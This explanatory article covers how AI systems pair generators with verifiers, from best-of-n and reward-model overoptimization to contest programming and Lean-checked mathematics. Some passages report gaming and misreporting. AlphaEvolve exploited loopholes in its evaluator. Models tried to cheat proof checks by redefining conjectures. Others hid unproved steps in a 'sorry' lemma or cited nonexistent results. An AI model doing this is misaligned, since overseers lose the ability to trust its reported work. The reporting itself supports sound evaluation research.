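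Since the effect differs so much between benchmarks, Iyengar proposes measuring it in a small trial before spending the full budget. His method, SPLIT, uses a set of tasks with known answers and typically 8 to 64 samples for each. It estimates how difficult the tasks are, how often the verifier is wrong and how much the errors of different models and repeated calls overlap. It then predicts whether the budget is best spent on more samples, a second model or more checking. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

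A fixed rule can fail. A software-repair agent with one attempt per task solved 32.5% of its tasks, but only 25.1% when a model acting as verifier filtered its attempts, because the verifier rejected some good solutions and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT also has weaknesses, since its trial must use the same generators as the final system, and it predicted success less accurately than a simple power law when the system submitted the candidate with the top score.

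### Picking the scorer's errors

With best-of-n, more samples raise the top score, but part of the increase comes from errors in the scoring. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much of the improvement was real. Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then picked the answer out of n that a smaller model scored highest and checked the large model's score for it.

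The smaller model's score kept rising with n. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell. The improvement R over a single random answer followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from the generator's usual output, α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. R is highest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d grows very slowly with n, R also declines slowly as n increases. If R peaks at about 150 samples, where d is 2, it doesn't return to zero until about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

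Part of the explanation is that choosing the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high by luck. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A candidate that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point is error. But this can't explain the decline in true quality, because true quality would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that something else must be involved.

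Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give one such explanation for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few samples, the means matter most, and with many samples, the spreads do. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The top wrong score catches up with the top right one at about

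n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

The value n* is only a rough guide to where accuracy begins to fall, and it is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated spreads. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000.

When the scores of right answers have the wider spread, accuracy approaches 100%, but more slowly than with an oracle. The failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially. Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling in time without an answer key. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. That assumption fails when wrong answers score higher on average, and then even a few extra samples lower accuracy.

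Training the scorer on more data raises the peak gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the peak gain to a + b√(log M), where M is the number of human-style comparisons used in training. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square-root term by only about 40%.

### When checking is easier than producing

Generate-and-test depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. The difference is greatest when the check adds information that the generator lacked. For example, multiplying two proposed prime factors of a large number is much easier than finding them. Running a program likewise shows what it does on a given input, which may not be clear from reading it.

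The gap is small when judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. In a chemistry question with four options, for example, recognizing the right option takes the same chemistry as choosing it. A judge may still catch a slip in the reasoning, but if it shares the generator's misconception, it will accept the same wrong answer.

Writing tests is sometimes easier than writing the program and sometimes not. In many contest problems, the hard part is finding a fast method, and a slow program that tries every possibility can supply the correct outputs for small inputs. When the hard part is understanding what the user wants, working out the expected output requires the same understanding as writing the program. It is also easier to show that a program is wrong than that it is right, because a single failing input proves an error, while passing a short list of tests does not rule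 out an error on some other input.

Even an easy check may not be accurate enough. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. About 91% of the answers it accepts would be correct if the model is right half the time, but only about 1% would be if the model is right once in a thousand samples.

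## Programs checked by running them, from AlphaCode to the contests of 2026

Programming contests suit generate-and-test because the organizers have already written tests for each problem. Each problem has a statement and usually one or two example tests, which contestants can run as often as they like. A server runs every submitted program on a much larger set of hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. The hidden tests are close to an oracle verifier, but contestants can use them only by submitting, and contests either penalize wrong submissions or limit how many programs can be submitted. A system that generates thousands of programs therefore has to use weaker checks of its own to choose a few to submit.

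### AlphaCode and its million samples

AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was the first system to perform about as well as a typical contestant. Its largest generator had 41 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions, including wrong ones. They labeled each training solution as correct or incorrect, and at contest time the system always set the label to "correct". It handled a new problem in four steps.

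1. The generator wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the system attached a random difficulty rating and random topic tags to each request.
2. The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99% of them.
3. A second model wrote new test inputs. The system ran the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs.
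4. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

The third step was necessary because problems in the final test set had an average of only 1.7 example tests each. Even a one percent pass rate would leave 10,000 programs out of a million, and on some problems tens of thousands passed. Some of the new inputs broke the problem's rules, but they still separated programs that behaved differently, so the system could avoid using several of its ten submissions on the same mistake. On about a tenth of the problems, no sample passed even the example tests.

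AlphaCode solved 34.2% of held-out problems with at most ten submissions per problem. In simulated entries to ten contests on Codeforces, a popular contest website, its average rank was within the top 54.3%. Each contest had more than 5,000 participants. The rank is an estimate because Codeforces also rewards speed, and the researchers had to simulate the timing. The average rank would have been within the top 48.4% under the most favorable assumptions and the top 77.2% under the least favorable.

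DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* describes the pipeline as a replacement for the trial and error of human contestants, who debug and test a program before submitting it. The generator wrote each program in one pass, without feedback from tests. Critics, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, doubted that the method could extend to much longer programs because of the number of samples it used.

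AlphaCode 2 kept the original pipeline but used generators built from Gemini Pro, a newer language model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the example tests removed about 95% of up to a million samples, and that a scoring model then chose the best program from each of the ten largest groups. The system solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for the original, and ranked at an estimated 85th percentile.

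AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million. The example tests would leave about five of those 100 programs on average, and the system may submit ten, so there is little left to select. Most of the reduction in samples therefore probably came from the better generator. Google DeepMind still called the full system too costly to operate at scale.

### Fifty submissions from ten thousand samples

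In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for high school students. The system was a version of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, with extra training on programming. Each of the olympiad's six problems is worth 100 points and is divided into subtasks with different limits on the input. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best result on each subtask.

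*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI selected from 10,000 programs that its model wrote for each subtask. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs and programs that checked whether those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. An input counted as valid if at least three quarters of the checking programs accepted it. The system grouped the candidate programs by their outputs on 256 valid inputs, then ranked the groups using a learned score, with penalties for candidates that failed tests. The researchers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.

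The system submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. Once a program had earned full marks on a subtask, its outputs served as a reliable new test. The system could then discard candidates for a harder subtask if they disagreed with that program on the easier inputs.

OpenAI compared this method with random selection and with a much higher submission limit.

| Submissions per problem | Selection | Score out of 600 |
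|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random | 156 on average |
| 50 | Full method | 213 |
| 10,000 | None | 362.14 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The contest entry scored 213, which put it at the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Selecting which programs to submit gained 57 points over choosing at random. Lifting the submission limit added another 149, for a total of 362, because the model had produced many good programs that the selector did not find. The 362 points measure coverage, since the official tests identified the successful programs.

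Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that o1-ioi achieved gold by generating up to 10,000 solutions and filtering them. But OpenAI reports two separate results, a filtered entry that scored 213, below the gold line, and a score above the line that involved no selection.

On simulated Codeforces contests, most of the gain came from the simplest part of the method, rejecting programs that failed the public tests. This raised the model's rating from 1807 with no filter to 2092. The full method raised it to 2214.

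### How o3 checked its own programs

OpenAI later gave the same six olympiad problems to o3, the successor to o1, which scored 395.64 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions. The model received each problem whole and produced 1,024 samples, and the system submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. This was still a selector, but it did not invent test inputs, group the samples or apply rules specific to the olympiad.

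Much of the checking now took place within a single sample, because the model could write and run code before giving its answer. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In an example OpenAI published, the inputs are random strings of one to four letters, each a or b. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and the model can look for the mistake before it finishes. The comparison does not catch a misreading of the problem, because both programs would then solve the same wrong task.

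According to OpenAI, this routine emerged during reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. OpenAI concludes that such habits worked better than the earlier selection method. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because o3 had also been trained more than o1-ioi and on more recent data, and OpenAI reports no run of o3 without self-checking. OpenAI tested o3 after the olympiad, but the training data ended before it, and OpenAI searched that data for the problems. o3 still had 50 attempts per problem, and its best result on each subtask counted.

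### The olympiad and the collegiate finals of 2025

At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system scored 533.29 points, which would have placed it sixth among 330 human contestants. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed the result to a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a highly customized system. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing the system used or how it achieved the score. The score measures the performance of the whole system, but not how many samples it drew or how much of the selection took place outside the model.

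At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students have five hours to solve twelve problems, and a program counts only if it passes every hidden test. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system submitted its programs to an official judge within the same five hours and solved all twelve. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest, which no human team solved, after nine submissions.

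Nine submissions are few compared with a million samples, but each one was run against the official tests. If only the ninth passed, the eight failures would have added 160 minutes to a human team's penalty time but would not have changed the ranking, because the contest ranks teams first by problems solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems in a combined time of 677 minutes. Google DeepMind (2025) says this would have ranked second.

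### What open models reveal about selection

Researchers at NVIDIA have published the kind of details missing from OpenAI's 2025 results. They work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a system called GenCluster, Samadi and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks of the 2025 olympiad. They then compared several ways of choosing 50 programs to submit for each problem.

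| Selector | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with the other programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament between groups | 446.75 |

Submitting from the largest groups first, as AlphaCode did, was no better than chance. These problems are so hard that correct programs are rare, and the programs in the largest groups often share a mistake. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning first, much as OpenAI had done with o3, was worse than chance. But choosing the program with the longest reasoning to represent each group in the tournament gave 446.75 points, against 406.49 for a random representative.

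In the tournament, gpt-oss-120b compared two programs from different groups and picked the better one. Each group played ten such games against random opponents, and the groups with the most wins went first. The tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing all the programs. The final score would have earned a gold medal, but it comes from a single run and is only ten points above the best silver medalist's.

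GenCorrect, a later NVIDIA method, uses the official scores to improve the next batch of programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) divides the 50 submissions into five rounds of ten. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs and the system submits ten that differ from one another. Before the next round, the model receives the best score so far on each subtask and three of the earlier programs.

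With GenCorrect, the larger of the two models averaged 343.9 points on the 2025 olympiad after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The same model scored 505 when it drew 200 samples without feedback and could submit all of them. GenCorrect nearly matched that score with a quarter of the submissions, although it generated up to five times as many programs. It helped much less on the 2025 collegiate problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passes, and the average rose from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6.

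Smaller models have also reached the gold threshold. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters, using 3 billion at a time, scored 439.28 points on the 2025 olympiad and solved ten of the twelve collegiate problems. Its olympiad score was only one point above the threshold.

### The contests of 2026

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers in each of two divisions. In 2026 OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system in both divisions as an exhibition. In the algorithm division, where a program must compute exact answers efficiently, the system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

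The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, describing the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program around it that let it use more computing, without internet access. After two hours and several attempts, the system had still not solved two of the problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. OpenAI's description omits how the surrounding program divided the work or chose what to submit.

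In August, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of their system on the 2026 olympiad before the problems became public, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4 points. The winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The system's score is unofficial because the olympiad did not supervise the run. It is still stronger evidence than the researchers' scores on the 2025 olympiad, their development benchmark, because the model could not have trained on the 2026 problems. The score reflects the model together with its feedback loop, since the system was built for this contest and could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

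### Searching with a score

Some tasks have no final pass mark, so a program can always score a little higher. In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's model. In 2026 the model won by a wide margin. Dębiak told Understanding AI, in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), that he guessed humans would need at least a few more days to match its score.

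Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) apply generate-and-test to tasks where programs can be scored automatically. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts for the model to improve. Scoring lets the search build on small improvements, whereas a pass-or-fail check gives no sign of progress until a candidate succeeds. Because later samples build on earlier ones, they are not independent, and the chance of success can rise from round to round.

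FunSearch looked for large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three possible values in each dimension and no three points on a line. It found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. Anyone can count the points and check every triple without trusting the program that produced them. AlphaEvolve can revise much longer programs than FunSearch can, and Google has used it to improve scheduling in its data centers. Both systems optimize whatever the evaluator measures, and AlphaEvolve has sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

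### From an outer filter to the model's own run

The clearest evidence that models can now check their own programs comes from an evaluation that gives no official feedback. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking by a company that tests models, uses the eighteen olympiad problems from 2024 to 2026. Each model works in an ordinary coding tool, where it can compile programs and run any tests it writes. It has only the material that contestants receive, without internet access or the official tests. It submits one final program per problem and receives no information about its score before then.

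As of October 12, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had solved all eighteen problems. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 32 minutes and $6.50 per problem, and Gemini 4 Argon about 24 minutes and $5.31. Each got full marks on the 2024 problems with one submission per problem, while o1-ioi had scored 213 out of 600 with up to fifty.

The 2024 problems had long been public, so newer models may have seen solutions in training. The 2026 problems are a fairer test because they appeared after the ranked models were trained. Vals AI reports average scores of 60.8% on the 2024 problems and 52.9% on the 2026 problems. Familiarity with the older problems may explain some of this drop, but the newer ones may also be harder. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra all scored 100% on the 2026 problems, and leaked solutions can't explain those scores.

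These later models do much of the filtering during their own runs. AlphaCode's generator received no test results, and a separate system did all the filtering. o3 could test and correct a program before submitting it, but the system around it still chose 50 samples for the official judge. In the Vals AI evaluation, the model alone decides when its program is good enough. The change is not universal. NVIDIA's 2026 system relies on repeated official scores, and OpenAI's AtCoder entry had additional software around the model.

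This also changes what counts as a single attempt. For AlphaCode, one sample was one program. In the Vals AI evaluation, a model may write, test and discard many programs before it leaves its final answer, and all of this counts as one attempt. A model with a high pass@1 may therefore have done a lot of generate-and-test within each run. The score does show that the model can choose its answer without an outside oracle, which AlphaCode's pass@k could not show.

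Contest problems make this self-checking unusually easy. The problem statement defines correct output exactly, and the model can run its program in seconds. A model asked to change a company's software may lack these advantages if the request is vague or the program depends on systems the model cannot run.

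## Proofs checked by machine

Lean comes close to an oracle verifier because a proof covers every case, while the tests in programming contests cover only some inputs. A model can also run Lean any number of times before it submits anything.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a formal statement and its proof. One example is the claim that x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The formal statement declares that x is a real number, lists the assumption −1 ≤ x, and ends with the conclusion 0 ≤ x^3 − x^2 − x + 1. One proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)^2 × (x + 1). The first factor is a square, and the assumption makes the second at least zero, so the product can't be negative.

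People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction". Each tactic is a program that works out the detailed steps, and it may contain mistakes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) explains that the tactics don't have to be trusted, because acceptance depends on the kernel, a core program that checks the steps they produce. A faulty tactic can make a good proof fail, but the kernel will still reject any bad step it produces.

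The kernel also allows axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Standard Lean mathematics needs only three. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another does the same for objects that a mathematician has declared equivalent, and the third is the axiom of choice. Anyone can add an axiom, including a false one, so a strict check rejects proofs that use any axiom beyond these three.

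The same rule catches "sorry", the word a Lean user writes in place of a missing proof. A file containing "sorry" still compiles, so a mathematician can sketch a long argument and fill in the gaps later. But "sorry" works by adding an axiom that proves whatever the gap requires, so a finished proof must not contain it.

A model can also try to cheat the check. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from Epoch AI, lists several ways to do so, such as changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or inserting a result that the kernel never examines. Its system takes only the text of the model's proof, compiles it in a clean environment, compares the statement with a trusted copy, and runs every step through a fresh kernel. Two independent checking programs still accepted different numbers of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, 147 and 144, mainly because five of the formal statements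 had an unusual defect.

A machine proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the accuracy ceiling calculated earlier stays near 100%, even for a generator that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts. False negatives are more common because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

### Proposing a proof and reading the errors

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop of model and checker built with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system.

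1. The language model receives a file with a formal statement and "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. The model edits the file, often splitting the proof into smaller lemmas, some of which it leaves as "sorry".
3. Lean compiles the file. If this fails, the error message goes into the model's next prompt.
4. If gaps remain after a series of such turns, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and a new series starts from that file.
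5. The loop ends when the file compiles without "sorry" and a separate check confirms that the statement has not changed.

Lean reports which step failed and which goals remain, so each attempt can build on the last. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to Lean helps on 100 statements that range from solved research problems to simple sanity checks. GPT-5.6 Luna proved 26.5% of them in one try without tools and 62% when it could use Lean over many turns. Claude Opus 5 improved from 38.6% to 68%.

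Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined failed searches. The model often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma, which was a slightly reworded version of the target, and marked it "sorry". Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and described it as a known result, but no such result existed. Both gaps are visible in Lean, whereas a hurried reader might miss them in ordinary prose.

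### AlphaProof and the olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's problems, the first medal-level result by an AI system. Experts had translated the problems into formal statements. AlphaProof worked in Lean and solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own symbolic checker, solved the geometry problem. The total of 28 points out of 42 matched a silver medal. Students have nine hours, but the systems' performance took "several days of computation", according to the research paper quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

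*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes the full method behind AlphaProof. The system is modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps in Lean and learns from the proofs it finds. For training, a language model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. A bad translation does little harm in training, because the system can still practice on a statement that differs from the original problem. Particle News reports that for difficult problems the system also generated many variants and trained on them before it answered.

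Two other Lean-based systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, reached the equivalent of a gold medal at the 2025 olympiad, according to *Formal Conjectures*. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Aristotle as combining a model trained to find Lean proofs, a tree search, and a component that reasons in ordinary language. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level that year with proofs in prose, which people had to grade.

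Specialized search now has less of an advantage over general models. On the 100 statements mentioned above, AlphaProof alone proved 43.1% with 1,000 search steps and 48.7% with 16,000. Claude Opus 5, a general model with access to Lean, proved 68%.

### Erdős problems and integer sequences

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many still open, which have become a popular test for AI systems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of them, and Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean, which can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that some of these problems already had solutions. Problem 397, for instance, had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's olympiad team.

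The May 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues is more informative because it reports how many problems the system attempted. The researchers ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems written in Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars for each solved problem. Two of the solved questions dated from 1970. One is whether an infinite set of whole numbers can be fairly dense if no member divides the sum of two larger members.

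For this run, the researchers used a more elaborate system than the basic loop. It kept a population of partial proofs and passed difficult lemmas to AlphaProof. Because Lean does not score partial proofs, a second language model compared them to decide which to develop.

The researchers then tried the basic loop on the nine solved problems, with 100 independent attempts at each, and it solved all nine. The elaborate system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but cost about twice as much on the others. The comparison favors the elaborate system because it covers only problems that system had solved. The researchers did not run the basic loop on the 344 problems that the elaborate system had failed to solve, and it could have solved some of them. It could also have missed some of the nine on a smaller budget.

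When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic loop with smaller Gemini models, the loop solved none of the nine problems. The checker was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the generator.

AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Adamczewski later gave the same 492 statements to newer models in a simple loop, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them. The improvement can't be attributed to the simpler loop alone, because the models were also two or three months newer. On a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, the best model settled 44. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points to the share settled.

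These conjectures are open, but most are obscure. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to choose them and told it to leave out famous problems. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia lists no literature on the underlying sequence. The results therefore show that models can prove new theorems cheaply, but provide less evidence about problems that many mathematicians have already failed to solve.

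### Ten results with certificates

The problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, are much better known. An internal version of the model later released as GPT-6 Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about groups and the algebras built from them, and proved new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The tokens used to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices.

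Lean had a different role here than in AlphaProof Nexus. The model found the arguments, people then used it to prepare manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean version of each argument only after that. On this account, Lean certified finished arguments and did not guide the search for them. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

OpenAI calls the ten results "a selection" and does not say how many problems the model attempted. Adamczewski criticizes this omission in such announcements generally.

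### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the allowed axioms, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. A wrongly formalized statement, or misformalization, can add an assumption, omit a condition, or use a different definition from the one the mathematician meant.

Formal Conjectures has fixed 291 such errors. Its audit of the 100 statements used to test the models found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

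Sometimes the original wording is at fault. Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs under one meaning. Mathematicians then amended the problems to specify lower density in one and upper density in the other, and the system solved those versions too. It also settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers found a candidate counterexample to the intended version numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

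An error in the formal statement doesn't always invalidate the result. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 included an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also covered the intended problem.

A search over many statements will tend to find the faulty ones, because they are often easier to prove. In an invented example, a collection of 1,000 statements contains 30 that are misstated in a way that makes them too easy to prove. If a system proves 20 of these and 29 of the other 970, about 41% of its accepted proofs are of misstated problems, although only 3% of the statements were faulty. A stricter proof checker would not help, because the kernel was correct to accept these proofs.

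The remedy is to review the statement, which is much shorter than the proof. Experts on the AlphaProof Nexus team checked the meaning of each Erdős statement after the system had solved it, and reviewed all 44 OEIS results. For the OEIS conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues also required proofs that the formal definition of each sequence gave the correct first few terms. Adamczewski did not review the statements for his 147 results and expects some to be faulty.

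*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigns one AI agent to compare the formal target with the original theorem before other agents spend hours proving it. This agent can report a mismatch but can't edit the file. Using a statement that other people wrote in advance also helps, because the system can't then adjust the statement to fit its proof.

### A false proof turned into a correct one

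Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not confirm the prose argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the polynomial x^3 − x^2 − x + 1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that it is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof used the factorization

x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)^2

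and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, however, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. The model returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)^2 (x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the argument that the user had supplied was still wrong.

The model is given a formal statement and a prose proof, and it revises its Lean version of the proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the accepted proof follows the prose, so the two are likely to differ. When the prose argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by using a different argument.

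### The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 as a long paper with a Lean version. The theorem is that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid, which covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. OpenAI took the formal statement from Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes, rather than writing its own.

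In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. One estimate in the paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and has an average of zero. An operator N measures how such a function changes along a fixed direction, and N^(−1) reverses this. The paper limits the size of the result and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its derivatives:

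Paper: ‖N^(−1)F‖_m ≤ C_m ‖F‖_(m+4)

Lean: ‖N^(−1)F‖_m ≤ K_m ‖F‖_(m+5)

Here ‖F‖_r is the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, and C_m and K_m are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version proves a weaker result than the paper because it needs control of five extra derivatives instead of four.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up F. Each wave corresponds to a pair of whole numbers k, and |k| is larger for faster waves. Reversing N can enlarge a wave by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|, which uses up one of the extra derivatives. The remaining terms shrink like (1 + |k|)^(−3) with four extra derivatives and like (1 + |k|)^(−4) with five. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. So the mismatch is no reason to think the paper's estimate is false, but Lean has not checked that estimate.

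Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate of fluid pressure that the paper uses to show that two solutions must coincide. The Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. Its bound also depends on how sharply the difference between the two solutions varies in space, and neither bound simply replaces the other.

The three mathematicians state in a disclaimer that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct. They argue that the Lean code does not verify the prose proof, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but reviewers can still compare particular lemmas, as the mathematicians did themselves.

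OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is compatible with the view of Hansen himself, who thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the main theorem is secure despite the mismatch. But the paper's own argument remains in doubt until somebody checks it, and a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

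OpenAI describes the code as formalizations of the "results presented in" its papers. That is accurate if it refers to the main theorems, but misleading if readers take it to include every lemma. Comparing the papers with the code could be partly automated. LeanMarathon, for example, keeps each prose lemma beside its Lean version and rejects changes that make the two cite different earlier results. This check could still miss a change from four derivatives to five, because both versions might cite the same results.

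## Proofs written in ordinary language and checked by people

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean, and mathematicians write most of their proofs in prose. A prose proof skips steps that its author expects readers to fill in, so checking it takes a reader who knows the subject, and that reader can make mistakes.

### Olympiad proofs without a proof checker

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems in prose, without Lean. Google DeepMind's silver-medal result a year earlier had used machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's model scored 35 of 42 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or outside help.

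The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI arranged for three former medalists to grade its solutions blind. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that a solution counted only if all three accepted it. OpenAI's score of 35 points is therefore the company's own claim, although it published the solutions and anyone can check them.

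OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the model thinks for hours and uses extra computation while it answers, but he gave no technical details. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it wrote one proof per problem or many, or how it chose which to submit. If it wrote many, it must have been fairly good at recognizing a sound proof without Lean or an answer key.

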